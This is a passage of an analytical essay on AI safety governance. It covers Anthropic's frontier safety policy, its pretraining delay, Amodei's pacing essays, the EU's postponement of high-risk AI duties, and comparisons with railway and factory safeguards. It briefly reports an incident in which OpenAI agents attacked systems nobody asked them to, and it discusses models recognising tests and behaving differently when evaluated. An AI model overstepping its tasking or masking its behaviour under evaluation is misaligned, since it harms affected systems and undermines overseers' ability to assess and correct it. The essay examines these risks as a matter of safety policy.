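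On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Eight days earlier it had added to the same document a statement that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Acting on a forecast makes sense when measurements come late. It is also nearly the opposite of removing human checks early, because the company is treating a danger, rather than a safeguard, as already present. But the public cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic had METR withhold the relevant predictions, arguing that they could help other developers.

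The policy does not require a pause once the threshold is met. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its important AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and assessments of its most capable models that make meaningful use of interpretability, but no measured level of interpretability performance decides whether those models go ahead. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry as a whole, under which developers would have to make a strong argument that their models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic will not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

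Anthropic did slow down a little, however. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and control its behaviour better, and no incident had prompted the delay. The delay was in keeping with the old policy, although the new one did not require it.

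The delay also counts against a prediction from October, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing for its share sale as meaning that the company would not slow down alone (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The six-week delay is short compared with the years between Amodei's own dates for powerful AI and a mature scan. But he called it very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

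In 2025, Amodei compared AI to a bus that people could steer but not stop. His view of slowing down had changed by September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. He cited AI's growing role in building AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He still opposes a halt, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

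That belief is the closest Amodei comes to justifying present work by future safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts it without argument. Mowshowitz also questions Anthropic's strategy of leading the field so that others copy its safety practices. A leader also pushes its competitors to move faster, which does more harm than good if its practices are inadequate. Amodei admits that leading speeds up the field, so he and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about how good the practices are.

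### Europe postpones its duties for high-risk AI

The European Union has postponed legal duties for developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers to manage risks, test for accuracy and design these systems so that people can oversee them. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

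The official reason was that the technical standards companies were supposed to use to work out how to comply in practice were late. Many national authorities were not ready either. The deferral resembles the extension of the deadline for positive train control, since the law itself does not remove any of the people who were checking the systems.

The comparison is imperfect because the postponed duties include human oversight as well as technical safeguards. American freight railroads kept their train crews while they waited for train control, but an employer that starts using a hiring program in 2027 may have nobody who can effectively question the program's decisions. Other European laws fill part of the gap, such as data-protection law, which gives people some rights to human review when a machine alone makes an important decision about them.

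The delay could also leave some systems permanently exempt. The Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their developers later change the design significantly, so a later start lets more systems qualify. The European Commission had good reason not to enforce requirements that companies could not yet interpret, but lawmakers could have required simpler measures in the meantime, such as a named person with the power to overrule the system. American regulators did something similar when they required a second employee in Metro-North's cabs.

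### How far the comparison with other industries goes

Factories and railways had people checking for errors before the new technology arrived, but nobody has ever been able to inspect all of a language model's internal reasoning. Releasing a model before interpretability works therefore usually means starting a new activity before its safeguard is ready, rather than removing a human check. Amtrak's first passenger run on the rebuilt line at DuPont was similar.

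Customers can still remove human checks too early. A bank would meet all four conditions if it dismissed its loan reviewers because it expected to be able to inspect its model's reasoning next year. In some places the law already prevents this. Amodei noted in 2025 that lenders could not use opaque models for some mortgage decisions because they had to be able to explain those decisions.

Another difference is that a factory can keep selling valves if it retains its inspector until the camera works, whereas an AI developer that waits for interpretability may have to withhold a useful product. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could bring many such cures sooner. Short of full release, a developer can still limit a model to less dangerous uses, keep people in charge of important decisions, or use other tools to monitor and restrict the model,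 though those tools need testing too.

The decision-makers also differ. A large American railway must convince a federal agency before running trains with one person, but under a frontier safety policy the developer writes the rules and mostly judges whether it has followed them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Anthropic agrees in principle that third parties should eventually decide which safety arguments are good enough. It has started to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Amodei has proposed laws requiring audits and limits on the speed of development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to publish a policy framework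 on the pace of development in January 2027.

Even a determined regulator would find it hard to design an equal-safety test for a new model, because there is no existing arrangement to match. Comparing each model with the previous one would let small increases in risk compound. If each may be up to 5% riskier than the last, the tenth successor could be 63% riskier than the original. Comparing a model with competitors' models is also weak, because every company can point to another that is no safer. A fixed limit on risk would avoid both problems, but Anthropic's experience with biology shows how hard it is to measure risk against such a limit.

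A model may also recognise a test and act more safely than it otherwise would. Other industries do not face this difficulty, because a part such as a cracked valve behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Interpretability could help by showing whether a model has recognised the test, which is a good reason to develop it even if it never provides a complete scan of the model.

The argument that going ahead brings the safeguard sooner is also stronger for AI than for the factory, where dismissing the inspector did little to get the camera ready sooner. Amodei compares studying the safety of 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models were too weak to deceive or cheat in any significant way. He thinks an extra year or two studying today's models before much more powerful ones arrive could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good argument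 for building and studying a model, but a weaker one for selling it straight away. Sales help pay for the research, and wide use reveals faults that a laboratory would miss, but a developer can learn a lot from a model before releasing it to the public.
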